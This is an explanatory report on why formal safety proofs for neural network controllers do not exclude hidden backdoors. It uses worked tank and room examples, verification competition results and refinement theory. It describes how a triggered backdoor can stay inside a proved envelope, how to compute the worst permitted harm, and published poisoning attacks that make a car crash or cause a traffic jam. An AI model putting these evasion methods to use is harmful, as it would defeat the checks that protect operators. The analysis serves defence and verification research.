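# Why verified safety properties of a learned controller do not rule out a backdoor

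## What is proved about a learned controller, and what is a backdoor?

A learned controller is a neural network that reads measurements of a physical process and outputs control actions, such as how hard to brake, how fast to spin a rotor or how much heat to put into a room. Engineers train these networks where a control law is hard to derive by hand, and use them in drones, legged robots, vehicles and power systems. Reading a network's weights reveals very little about what it will do, so researchers in formal verification try to prove by computation that the network and the process together stay within stated limits. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in the controller and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Software can already produce safety proofs for small controllers, but such a proof does not by itself rule out a backdoor.

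### The closed loop

Take a heated room. Every ten minutes a controller reads the temperature and sets the heater, while the room leaks heat to the street. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one widely used verifier, write the general arrangement as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)).

The state x(t) describes the process at step t, here by its temperature. The controller π turns the state into an action, here an amount of heat. The disturbance w(t) is everything the controller does not choose, here the weather. The function f is the plant, which is the physical process or, in a proof, the mathematical model of it. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, since each acts on the other at every step.

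Suppose that in each ten-minute step the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the outside temperature, and that the outside temperature stays between 9 and 11 degrees. Then f(x, u, w) = 0.9x + u + w, where u is the number of degrees the heater adds and w lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Let the controller be a network with a single neuron, π(x) = max(0, 11 − 0.5x). When the room is at 20 degrees, the controller adds one degree per step, which exactly replaces the loss when it is 10 degrees outside.

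A proof also needs a specification, the formal statement to be proved about the closed loop. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that "as desired" is ambiguous without a formal model. In such a model, a behaviour is a sequence of states, and a specification defines which sequences are acceptable. For the room, it might require the temperature to always stay between 18 and 22 degrees. The states that a specification permits make up its envelope.

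### What the usual proofs state

A reachability proof covers a fixed number of steps, T. Write X₀ for the initial set (the states from which the proof assumes the plant starts), W for the disturbances it allows and A for the unsafe states. The claim is then:

for every x(0) in X₀, every sequence of disturbances in W and every t from 0 to T, the state x(t) lies outside A.

The states that the loop can enter from X₀ form the reachable set. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) pair this "avoid" property with a "reach" property, which requires every trajectory to enter a goal set at some step up to T. A robot that has to cross a room without touching the table needs both. Neither property covers what happens after step T.

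Removing the time limit takes a different argument. One picks a set C of safe states and proves it invariant, meaning that a trajectory which starts in C never leaves. The usual evidence is a barrier certificate, a function h that is zero or positive on C and negative everywhere else. For a plant that moves in steps it is enough that

h(f(x, π(x), w)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) for every x in C and every w in W,

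with some fixed α above 0 and at most 1. Inside C the right-hand side is never negative, so the next state lies in C too, and the same reasoning applies to the state after it. Li and colleagues give the counterpart for continuous time and no disturbance, ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), under which h may fall but must fall ever more slowly as it nears zero. In the heated room h(x) = 4 − (x − 20)² works with α = 1. From any temperature between 18 and 22 degrees the next one lies between 19.1 and 20.9, whatever the permitted weather.

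Invariance would still allow the room to wander between 18 and 22 for ever. A proof of stability adds that the plant settles at its set point x\*. It rests on a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at x\*, positive elsewhere, and shrinks at every step:

V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) for every x in S, with some κ above 0.

If S is invariant, every trajectory that starts in S converges to x\*. When the outside temperature is exactly 10 degrees, the room's distance from 20 degrees is multiplied by 0.4 at each step, so V(x) = (x − 20)² is multiplied by 0.16.

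Real weather varies, so the loop can't be expected to converge to a point. Li and colleagues give a weaker theorem for that case. If a disturbance adds at most ν to V in one step, and ν ≤ κρ for some level ρ, then a state with V(x) ≤ ρ moves to one with V at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The loop therefore stays in the region where V ≤ ρ. In continuous time, they also leave a small neighbourhood of the set point out of the check, and they prove that trajectories enter a small region around x\*. The word "stable" on a data sheet may well refer to one of these weaker properties.

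Someone must find h or V before a verifier can check it. Researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate, either alongside the controller or after it, and add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data.

### How a verifier bounds a network

All of these statements cover infinitely many states, so simulation cannot prove them. Verifiers instead work on whole boxes of states at once. The crudest method is interval arithmetic, and even the one-neuron heater shows how it goes wrong.

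Suppose the temperature x starts anywhere between 19 and 21 degrees. The heater adds 11 − 0.5x, which is between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees. The lower bound on the next temperature is then 0.9·19 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 18.5, and the upper bound is 0.9·21 + 1.5 + 1.1 = 21.5. Repeating the step from this wider range gives 17.8 to 22.2, which exceeds the envelope on both sides, although the actual temperature stays inside it. The bounds are too wide because the method combines the coldest room with the weakest heating. That pair never occurs, since this controller heats a cold room more.

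Keeping the action as a formula in x fixes this. The neuron is active on the whole starting box, so u = 11 − 0.5x exactly, and substituting this into the plant gives 0.4x + 11 + w. The next temperature lies between 19.5 and 20.5, which is narrower than the starting box, as it should be.

In larger networks, some neurons are on in one part of the box and off in another, so no single straight line describes them. The verifier α,β-CROWN encloses each of these neurons between two lines. If the input z of a neuron max(0, z) ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) and the lower line is αz, with α chosen between 0 and 1 to give a tight result. The verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer, working backwards from the output, until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the original input.

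The upper line can overestimate the heating. If the room had started anywhere from 19 to 23 degrees, z would have run from −0.5 to 1.5, and the line would allow 0.375 degrees of heating at 22 degrees, where the true figure is zero. Splitting the box at 22 degrees removes the overestimate, because the neuron is then active throughout one piece and inactive throughout the other. This splitting is called branch and bound. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such pieces at once.

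The verifier computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and is usually somewhat larger. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. This makes the verifier sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. If the larger set does contain an unsafe state, the reachable set may still contain none, as the interval calculation for the room showed, so Akinwande and colleagues report such a result as inconclusive rather than unsafe. To show that a property is false, a tool has to find an actual trajectory that violates it. Searching for one is called falsification, and failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

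### What present tools can handle

The best public record of what verification tools can handle is a yearly friendly competition at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on twelve benchmark plants. The plants have two to twelve state variables, and no controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Five of the twelve benchmarks are fairly representative.

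| Plant | State variables | Controller network | Horizon | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s, 50 control steps | all four tools verify it, each in under 4 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | three tools verify it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | all four verify one controller, two verify the other |
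| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | CORA verifies it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | no tool verifies it |

Besides size, the specification and the training method affect whether a controller can be verified and how long that takes. The docking plant has simple dynamics and only four state variables, but it remains unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear specification. The specification caps the craft's speed at a limit that grows with the distance to the other craft, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares of the state variables. The two robot controllers have the same architecture and task, but the designers trained one of them on whole sets of states to make it easier to verify. CORA takes 2 seconds for that one and almost 7 minutes for the other.

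A tool can also succeed by verifying a system from a smaller set of initial states. JuliaReach can verify the quadrotor only from an initial set a hundred times narrower than the prescribed one in each of six dimensions. CORA verifies a pole-balancing cart after shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the volume.

Year-to-year progress on this suite has been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same twelve plants with five tools. Sasaki and colleagues find essentially the same verdicts for the four tools that returned, though JuliaReach was much faster. In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, a new method from outside the competition that splits boxes in the middle of a trajectory as well as at its start. They tested it on discrete-time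 versions of nine of the plants, where it certified six of the eight specifications that hold. Neither CLIPPER nor any other tool in the comparison could certify the quadrotor or the docking craft. CORA does prove the quadrotor safe in the competition, but the two results are consistent because the tests use different mathematical models of it.

The choice of model can change whether a controller meets its specification. In the competition's pendulum benchmark, the network samples the state at intervals and holds its action in between, and three tools verify the controller under that model. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and the same controller then violates its specification.

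The specification for the cruise controller, one of the successes, covers a single scenario in which the car ahead suddenly slows down. At the start, the controlled car's speed is between 30 and 30.2 in the benchmark's units, the other car's speed is between 32 and 32.2, and the gap is between 79 and 100. The proof shows that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the controlled car's speed. This is a genuine theorem about the network, but it is much narrower than the claim "the cruise controller is verified". Proofs by barrier or Lyapunov function have no time limit, but they too hold for a stated region, set of disturbances and model.

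Verifiers can handle networks with well over a thousand neurons when the property concerns the network alone. In a closed loop, the over-approximation at each step carries into the next, so the errors accumulate. Akinwande and colleagues judge that current solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics that autonomous machines require.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour deliberately hidden in a controller that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a state of the plant, a pattern in the measurements or a sequence of events. In the simplest case, the controller outputs whatever the attacker chose when its input is in a set Z, and otherwise acts as a controller without a backdoor would, or closely enough that nobody notices. For example, a heater with a backdoor might run normally all winter and switch to a different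 heating pattern after one particular reading. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor, since the attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to produce by chance.

An ordinary bug can look the same as a backdoor from outside. A network may respond badly in some small region because its training data contained no examples from there, and a verifier given only the weights cannot determine whether anyone intended the behaviour. With a backdoor, somebody put the behaviour there and knows how to trigger it. If a bug affects one situation in ten million, users can hope to meet it rarely. But an attacker can activate a backdoor by supplying its trigger, however rarely that trigger occurs in normal use.

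Adversarial examples also involve an attacker, but one who acts after the network has been trained. Sasaki and colleagues recall the classic demonstration, in which a hardly perceptible change to an image caused a successfully trained network to misclassify it. Nobody had tampered with the training; the weakness was a by-product, and the attacker had to search for an input that exploited it. With a backdoor, the attacker first chooses the trigger and the response, then arranges for the network to connect them. The trigger can therefore be any input the attacker expects to be able to bring about, not just a small change to a normal one.

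An attacker can insert a backdoor in several ways. One is to poison the training data, for example by adding demonstrations in which the trigger appears together with the unwanted action. The unicycle controller in the table learned by imitating another controller, so whoever supplies the demonstrations could do this. If the network learns by trial and error in simulation, as the docking controller did, the attacker can tamper with the simulator or the reward. Someone with access to the finished network can alter its weights directly. The attacker can also leave the network unchanged and add a module next to it, in the code that scales the input measurements or the output actions.

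Suppose a supplier gives a buyer a controller with a machine-checked proof that, for the stated model, initial set and disturbances, the closed loop never leaves its envelope and returns to its set point. The verifier is sound and was run correctly. The buyer did not train the network and cannot vouch for everyone who had access to the data, simulator, weights or surrounding code. What does the proof establish about behaviour that somebody may have hidden in the controller?

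## Why can a safety proof and a backdoor both be true of the same controller?

The proof shows that, under its assumptions, everything the controller does, hidden or not, keeps the plant inside the envelope and returns it to its set point. Many different controllers meet that specification, and some of them contain a backdoor, so the proof does not show that the controller does only what its designers intended.

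### A specification accepts a set of controllers

A safety proof shows that a controller's closed loop satisfies a specification φ. The proof rules out a backdoor only if no controller with a backdoor can satisfy φ. That depends only on φ, so a better verifier would not change it.

For the specification "start in the envelope C and never leave it", one can describe this set action by action. Let U be the actions that the actuator can deliver. The safe action set at a state x is then

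A(x) = {u in U : f(x, u, w) lies in C for every w in W}.

Suppose that the safe action set A(x) is never empty for x in C, that the plant starts in C, and that the controller picks an action from A(x) at every step. Each next state then lies in C, where the controller again has a safe action to pick, so the plant never leaves C. Conversely, if the controller picks an action outside A(x), some permitted disturbance will push the plant out of C. Keeping the plant in C under every permitted disturbance is therefore equivalent to always choosing from A(x). This holds however the controller computes the action, whether from the state, an irrelevant sensor, the date or a coin toss.

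Control theorists often state their results in this form. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the theory, defines the set of all actions at a state x that satisfy the barrier condition for continuous time. It states that any controller choosing from this set keeps the plant safe, provided that its action never changes too steeply with the state. A companion theorem for stability allows the controller any action that makes a Lyapunov function fall fast enough. The same idea is common in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes action masking, which lets the learner choose freely among the provably safe actions in each state.

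A controller can satisfy a safety specification and still have a backdoor if the specification leaves it a choice of actions. If two controllers, π₀ and π₁, always choose from A(x), then so does a combined controller that uses π₁ whenever some signal z lies in a set Z and π₀ otherwise. The combined controller therefore satisfies the specification too. If someone secretly built it that way, it has a backdoor, and Z is the trigger. A specification of this kind can rule out such switching only if A(x) contains a single action in every state the plant can reach, which would completely determine the controller's behaviour. How much the difference between π₀ and π₁ matters depends on the plant and on how wide the envelope is.

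### A tank with a second measurement

A pump keeps the water in a tank near a mark. Let x be the deviation of the level from the mark in metres, u the change that the pump makes in one step, and w the change caused by uneven demand:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

The specification requires |x| ≤ 2 at all times, since beyond that the tank overflows or runs dry. Demand can move the level by 0.1 metres, so an action is safe if it would bring the level to within 1.9 metres of the mark before demand has its effect:

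A(x) = {u : |u| ≤ 0.5 and |x + u| ≤ 1.9}.

Even at the upper edge of the envelope, two metres above the mark, the pump can take any action from −0.5 to −0.1. When the level is within 1.4 metres of the mark, which is 70 per cent of the envelope, A(x) contains every action the pump can take, so the safety specification does not constrain the controller there.

An honest controller applies u = −0.5x, clipped at ±0.5, which removes half of the deviation at each step, as far as the pump allows. The backdoored controller has a second input z, such as the water temperature, which has no effect on the level. At ordinary values of z, it acts exactly like the honest controller. While z holds one rare value, it applies u = −0.5(x − 1.7), clipped in the same way, which in effect moves its set point to 1.7 metres above the mark.

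The same proof covers both controllers. Let c be the current set point, which is 0 for honest behaviour and 1.7 for triggered behaviour, and let x be any value with |x| ≤ 2.

- If x is within one metre of c, the clipping has no effect and x + u = (x + c)/2, halfway between the level and the set point. Since |x| ≤ 2 and |c| ≤ 1.7, this gives |x + u| ≤ 1.85.
- If x is more than one metre from c, the pump moves the level by 0.5 metres towards c and cannot overshoot it. From above c the new level is x − 0.5, which is at most 1.5 and more than c + 0.5. From below c it is x + 0.5, which is at least −1.5 and less than c − 0.5. Either way |x + u| ≤ 1.5.

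So |x + u| never exceeds 1.85, and after the disturbance the level is at most 1.95 metres from the mark. The bound holds whichever value c has at that step, so the trigger can appear and disappear during a run without invalidating the proof.

The two set points nevertheless lead to very different levels. Once the level is within a metre of c, its distance d from c becomes at most 0.5d + 0.1 at the next step. A distance above 0.2 therefore shrinks towards 0.2, and a distance of 0.2 or less stays within that limit. The level settles within 0.2 metres of the mark under the honest controller, and between 1.5 and 1.9 metres above it under the triggered one. If the level starts at the mark and demand is steady, it passes through 0.5, 1.0 and 1.35 metres and reaches 1.525 metres four steps after the trigger appears.

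A network of max(0, ·) neurons cannot jump at a single value of z, but it can approximate such a jump. Let c = 1.7·s(z), where s equals 1 at the trigger value, falls to 0 on either side of it, and is 0 everywhere else. Six neurons are enough to compute the resulting controller exactly inside the envelope. The safety proof still holds because it uses only the fact that c lies between 0 and 1.7. It does not depend on where s is nonzero, so someone can complete it without discovering the trigger value or even that a trigger exists.

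For each of five levels, the table lists the actions the safety specification allows and what each controller does. The third column is for a convergence condition, |x + u| ≤ 0.75|x|, which requires the pump to reduce the deviation by at least a quarter at every step.

| Level x | Safe action set | Actions that also meet the convergence condition | Honest action | Triggered action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
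| −2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 only | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1.7 | −0.5 to 0.2 | −0.5 to −0.425 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.5 only | −0.5 | −0.15 |

A safety filter would not help the tank's owner either. Ames and colleagues describe a common design that solves a small optimisation problem alongside an existing controller to replace each proposed action with the nearest safe one. They present this minimal change to the controller as a strength. In the tank, every triggered action is already safe, so such a filter would pass it on unchanged.

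### Proving convergence for every value of z

The backdoored controller fails the convergence condition, provided that the verifier has to check it for every z:

|x + π(x, z)| ≤ 0.75|x| for every x with |x| ≤ 2 and every z in the sensor's range.

The honest controller satisfies this condition. Within a metre of the mark, it halves the deviation. Further out, where the deviation is at most two metres, it removes 0.5 metres, which is at least a quarter of the deviation. With the disturbance added, the condition alone keeps the level within 0.4 metres of the mark in the long run, and the halving near the mark tightens that to 0.2. At x = 1.7, the triggered controller leaves the pump off, so the level stays at 1.7 metres when the condition requires 1.275 or less. A sound verifier therefore cannot prove the property. If it also finds the violation, its counterexample will consist of a level and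 the temperature that triggers the backdoor.

Now suppose that the engineer fixes z at a normal value z₀ and proves

|x + π(x, z₀)| ≤ 0.75|x| for every x with |x| ≤ 2.

At z₀ the function s is zero, so the backdoored network computes exactly what the network without the backdoor does, and it passes verification. The theorem is correct, but it only describes the network with its second input fixed at z₀. In the installed network, that input comes from a thermometer and can vary.

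This mistake is easy to make because the standard formulation has no place for z. Li and colleagues write the Lyapunov condition for a controller that reads only the state. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained networks to steer a wheeled robot and a quadrotor past obstacles, penalising loose reachable-set bounds during training so that a fast verifier could confirm the result afterwards. Their controllers also read only the state, which is fine when the network has no other inputs. But an engineer who wants to put the tank into the same form has to deal with the temperature input, and setting it to a typical value looks harmless because temperature doesn't affect the level. An attacker can also exploit inputs and states that an analysis leaves out in other ways.

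Requiring convergence for every z catches this particular backdoor because the attacker wanted to hold the level in the wrong place, but more than one controller meets that condition. At a level of one metre, the table allows any action between −0.5 and −0.25, and a controller may switch between those values in response to any signal without violating the condition. A backdoor that made the tank return to its mark more slowly than usual, or in a different pattern, would also meet it.

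### How a network inherits a safety proof

The safety proof for the backdoored tank controller took a few lines because the safe action sets were easy to write down. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns the same idea into a method for real plants, called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a control envelope, which is an abstract control program that leaves some decisions open and lists, for each state, the actions a controller may take. Elsewhere in this report, "envelope" on its own means a set of states.

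The running example is cruise control. A car approaches another car that drives at constant speed, and the controller chooses a new acceleration at least every T seconds. The control envelope always permits full braking. It permits holding the relative speed, or any other acceleration within the car's limits, only under conditions that ensure the car can still brake in time later. The method has three steps.

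1. Someone proves that every controller which follows the control envelope keeps the gap between the cars positive for ever. The proof is in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, and a theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks it. It relies on an invariant, which here requires that the car is never so close that full braking could no longer prevent a crash.
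2. A technique called ModelPlex converts the control envelope into a formula, permitted(x, u), which is true when the control envelope allows action u in state x.
3. A neural network verifier searches for a state x that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's action g(x) is not permitted.

If a sound verifier establishes that there is no such state, Teuber and colleagues' soundness theorem guarantees that the control loop containing the network is safe for unlimited time. The verifier never follows a trajectory, so over-approximation errors do not build up from step to step. However, the method requires a proven control envelope, and the formulas are hard for network verifiers because they contain products of variables and many nested cases. For an aircraft case study, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion separate queries, whereas their procedure for handling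 such formulas needed about 19,000.

The method found real faults as well as proving safety. In the first version of the paper, Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons and found that it chose an unsafe action on about 3 per cent of its inputs, which led to crashes. They retrained it with extra runs starting from those inputs. Their tool then certified the network for trips of any length, except at very small gaps, where they propose emergency braking as a backup. They also analysed existing networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with six layers of 45 neurons. For intruders in level flight, and excluding the "clear of conflict" advisory, they proved the networks safe for two of the eight possible previous advisories and found counterexamples for the other six.

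### What refinement keeps and what it leaves open

The step that extends safety from the control envelope to the network is called refinement. One program refines another if the second can do everything the first can. Safety means that the gap stays positive in every run, whichever permitted actions the controller takes. The network's runs are a subset of those the control envelope allows, so they are safe too.

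The same reasoning doesn't show which subset of the permitted actions the network uses. Full braking satisfies the cruise-control formula in every state, even when the next car is a kilometre ahead. A network that drives normally but brakes as hard as it can whenever the gap and the relative speed take one particular pair of values therefore refines the control envelope. VerSAILLE would correctly certify it as safe under this model, which doesn't include a car behind. The control envelope also allows a controller to keep up with traffic, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the network will do so, because a controller that always brakes follows the envelope too.

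Researchers leave this freedom in on purpose. In the paper that introduced a tool for deriving control envelopes automatically, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, define one solution as better than another if it covers more states or, when the states are the same, permits more actions in them. One of their examples is a train that must stop before the end of the track assigned to it. Their condition for accelerating is that the remaining distance exceeds

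vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B),

where v is the speed, A the acceleration, B the braking deceleration and T the longest time between decisions. For a train at 20 metres per second with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, that comes to about 230 metres, of which 200 are the distance it needs to stop from its present speed. Whenever more track than that remains, the train may accelerate or brake as it pleases. Nothing in the safety condition requires it to arrive.

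A single safety proof covers every controller that follows the control envelope, so engineers can tune each one for fuel use or comfort without proving safety again. They can also use the envelope to monitor an untrusted controller while it runs. Later work has extended the range of properties without removing this freedom. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) derive control envelopes that can guarantee reaching a goal as well as avoiding danger. Every controller that follows such an envelope achieves the stated objective, and they name the pursuit of "additional, unmodeled and possibly changing secondary goals" as the benefit. They have the operator's goals in mind, but the proof also holds for a controller that pursues an attacker's goals within the envelope.

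Software engineers had noticed the problem long before anyone verified neural networks. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, describe a formal specification as a family of possible implementations, from which refinement selects one. They consider a malicious developer who uses a weakness in the specification to hide a trap in the product, and who can still supply a machine-checked proof that the product complies. One of their examples, the integer square root, has a specification without this weakness. The integer square root of n is the whole number r with r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². Only one r satisfies this for each n, so a backdoor cannot change the output without violating the specification. It could still change the running time, which the specification does not constrain. Control specifications rarely determine the output so completely, because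 designers want the controller to have room to perform well.

Refinement does not even preserve every property. If a program may print 0 or 1 at random, its output gives no information about a secret bit. A program that always prints the secret bit refines it, since the original could have produced each of the same outputs. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, calls this the refinement paradox. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives an example with message passing, in which the abstract system hides the receiver's full status from the sender, but an implementation that correctly refines it leaks information about that status. The backdoored tank has the same defect. Anyone who watches its level can learn whether the temperature has taken its rare value, and this leak can be detected only by comparing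 runs with different temperatures.

### Does a proof over all inputs not cover the trigger?

One might object that a proof over all inputs leaves no room for a backdoor, because those inputs include the trigger. If the verifier has checked every level and every temperature, it has also checked the rare temperature that triggers the backdoor.

The objection is right that the safety proof for the tank covers the rare temperature. The proof correctly shows that the level stays within two metres of the mark at that temperature, but it shows nothing else about what happens there. A verifier that checks only whether |x| ≤ 2 does not detect that the set point has moved. Detecting that requires checking the set point itself for every z.

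A safety proof does rule out any backdoor that would break the proved property. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack on reinforcement learning with safety constraints, in which a user outsources the training or downloads a finished network. It defines a backdoored controller as one that acts safely in normal states but chooses unsafe actions once a trigger appears in its input, driving the expected safety cost above its limit. The trigger does not affect how the plant moves. No proof can show that such a controller keeps the cost below the limit for every input, including triggered ones, because the claim is false. Testing might well miss the fault. When Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship through wind, it performed very well on average, and only verification revealed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space. That weakness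 was unplanned, but a verifier would treat a planted one the same way.

So a safety proof over all inputs limits an attacker to harm that the specification permits. The protection this gives depends on how much of what the owner cares about is in the specification. If the tank's owner is equally content with every level between −2 and 2 metres, the offset backdoor does no harm and the proof has excluded everything that matters. But most owners care about more than the specified property. The designers of the collision-avoidance networks wanted them to keep aircraft apart while sending pilots as few alerts as possible, and the formula that Teuber and colleagues checked covers only the separation. A network that sent needless advisories at a certain combination of height and speed would satisfy the formula, as long as the control envelope allowed each advisory.

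## How much harm can a backdoor do inside the permitted envelope?

Once someone has chosen a way to measure harm, the answer is a number, and for a simple plant one can calculate it. Let h(x, u) be the harm done in one step. For the tank, take h = x², so that a level two metres off the mark counts four times as much as a level one metre off. The worst harm that a specification φ permits is then

H(φ) = the maximum, over all controllers that satisfy φ and all allowed disturbances, of the long-run average of h(x(t), u(t)).

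H(φ) is the maximum average harm over all controllers that satisfy φ. A backdoored controller with a valid proof of φ is one of these controllers, so its average harm cannot exceed H(φ), whatever its trigger is. An attacker can get close to H(φ) by making the trigger activate the most harmful of them.

In the tank, the most harmful safe controller aims for 1.9 metres above the mark at every step, the highest level that the safe action set allows. If demand keeps pushing the level up, the water stands at two metres and the harm is 4 per step. The offset backdoor, which holds the level between 1.5 and 1.9 metres, causes between 2.25 and 3.61 per step. The honest controller causes at most 0.04 once it has settled within 0.2 metres of the mark. The safety proof therefore limits harm to 100 times the most that the owner sees in normal operation, and the offset backdoor causes more than half of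 the harm that this limit allows.

The calculation is ordinary optimal control with the sign reversed. An engineer looking for the best controller works backwards from the last step and picks the cheapest action in each state. Here one picks the most harmful safe action instead. With J₀ = 0, the worst total harm over n steps is

Jₙ(x) = the maximum, over u in A(x) and w in W, of h(x, u) + Jₙ₋₁(f(x, u, w)).

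A computer can tabulate H(φ) for a plant with a few state variables. For larger plants the table becomes too big, and H(φ) has to be bounded instead. The harm done by any demonstrated attack that stays within the limits is a lower bound on H(φ), so the attack literature is a useful source of these bounds.

*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) also treats the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker chooses a control policy and a trigger to maximise the total return under its own reward function. The policy must be stealthy, meaning that it stays close to optimal while the trigger is absent. Adding the owner's specification as a second constraint would give the worst permitted harm of a stealthy backdoor. In the tank, the stealth constraint does not reduce the harm the attacker can do, because it restricts only the untriggered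 behaviour.

### What a tighter envelope buys

Narrowing the envelope reduces the harm a backdoor can do within it. If the specification requires the level to stay within b metres of the mark, the worst permitted harm is b², so halving b reduces it by three quarters. The last two columns of the table show some of the drawbacks of a narrower envelope.

| Half-width b of the envelope | Worst permitted harm per step | Gentlest controller u = −kx that passes | Overestimate the verifier can afford on the honest controller |
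|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4 | k = 0.05 | 0.4 m |
| 1 m | 1 | k = 0.1 | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 | k = 0.2 | 0.15 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.04 | k = 0.5 | none |

The third column concerns controllers that remove a fraction k of the deviation at each step. Demand can push the level outwards by 0.1 metres, so at the edge of the envelope the correction kb must be at least 0.1. With b = 0.2, k must be at least 0.5, so the specification rejects every such controller that is gentler than the honest one, even if it has no backdoor. Some owners want a gentler controller. If demand varies independently from step to step, a controller with k = 0.1 needs pump actions only about 40 per cent as large (in root mean square) as one with k = 0.5, because it lets the tank absorb the unevenness, which may be why the owner built the tank.

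The fourth column is about false rejections by the verifier, which usually overestimates the reachable set. From anywhere in an envelope of half-width b = 0.5 metres, the honest controller brings the level to within 0.35 metres, so the verifier can overestimate by 0.15 metres and still succeed. With b = 0.2, the level can return to exactly 0.2 metres, the edge of the envelope, so any overestimate makes the result inconclusive.

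The owner also loses flexibility, because the tank now has to start near the mark and nobody can fill it ahead of a busy morning.

A narrow envelope limits only the harm that depends on the water level. With b = 0.2, a controller may move the water back and forth forever between 0.1 metres above the mark and 0.1 metres below it. This takes a pump action of 0.2 at every step, even when demand is calm and the honest controller would leave the pump idle.

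### What a stability proof leaves open

Requiring convergence would rule out that endless back-and-forth in calm conditions, but it would still allow a milder version. Suppose the Lyapunov function is V = |x|, there is no disturbance, and the level is close enough to the mark that the pump does not reach its limits. The action u = −0.5x turns a level x into 0.5x, while u = −1.5x turns it into −0.5x. Both halve |x| at each step, so V falls through the same values and no condition on V distinguishes the two controllers. Yet the second moves the pump three times as far and overshoots the mark at every step.

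More generally, the condition |x + u| ≤ (1 − κ)|x| permits every action between −κx and −(2 − κ)x. Starting from x₀, any controller needs actuator travel (the sum of |u| over all steps) of at least |x₀| to bring the level to the mark. The worst permitted controller uses

|x₀| (2 − κ)/κ.

This is three times the minimum for κ = 0.5 and seven times for κ = 0.25, the rate in the tank's convergence condition. Proving faster convergence narrows the gap, to only 22 per cent above the minimum at κ = 0.9, but that specification accepts only controllers that remove at least nine tenths of any deviation in a single step.

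When demand is uneven, the extra pumping never stops. Both controllers keep the level within 0.2 metres of the mark in the long run. If the disturbances are independent and equally likely in either direction, the size of the deviation also has the same probability distribution under both. An operator who plotted how often each deviation occurred would see no difference, even though the pump worked three times as hard under the second controller. The operator could detect the second controller from the order of the readings, because the level tends to jump from one side of the mark to the other.

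### A car that can cause a crash or a traffic jam

*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor experiment with one harm that a usual safety property forbids and one that it permits. The experiment simulated 21 vehicles on a single-lane ring road 230 metres long. When people drive all of them, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves. A single automated car can smooth these out in about 50 seconds. Its controller, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, observes the motion of that car and the one in front.

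The assumed attacker supplies the trained network and later drives the car in front. Wang and colleagues retrained a clean controller on a mix of its own normal behaviour and examples that paired certain combinations of speeds and distance with the wrong acceleration. The attacker can create those combinations on the road by driving the car in front.

In the congestion attack, the automated car braked at 2.1 metres per second squared where the clean controller would have accelerated slightly. Five seconds later it sped up again. Stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds after the trigger, and some vehicles came to a halt. In the crash attack, which Wang and colleagues call an insurance attack, the car accelerated into the slowing vehicle ahead. The attack worked in all 20 traffic situations they tried on the single-lane road. The clean controller braked and avoided the collision in the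 test they ran.

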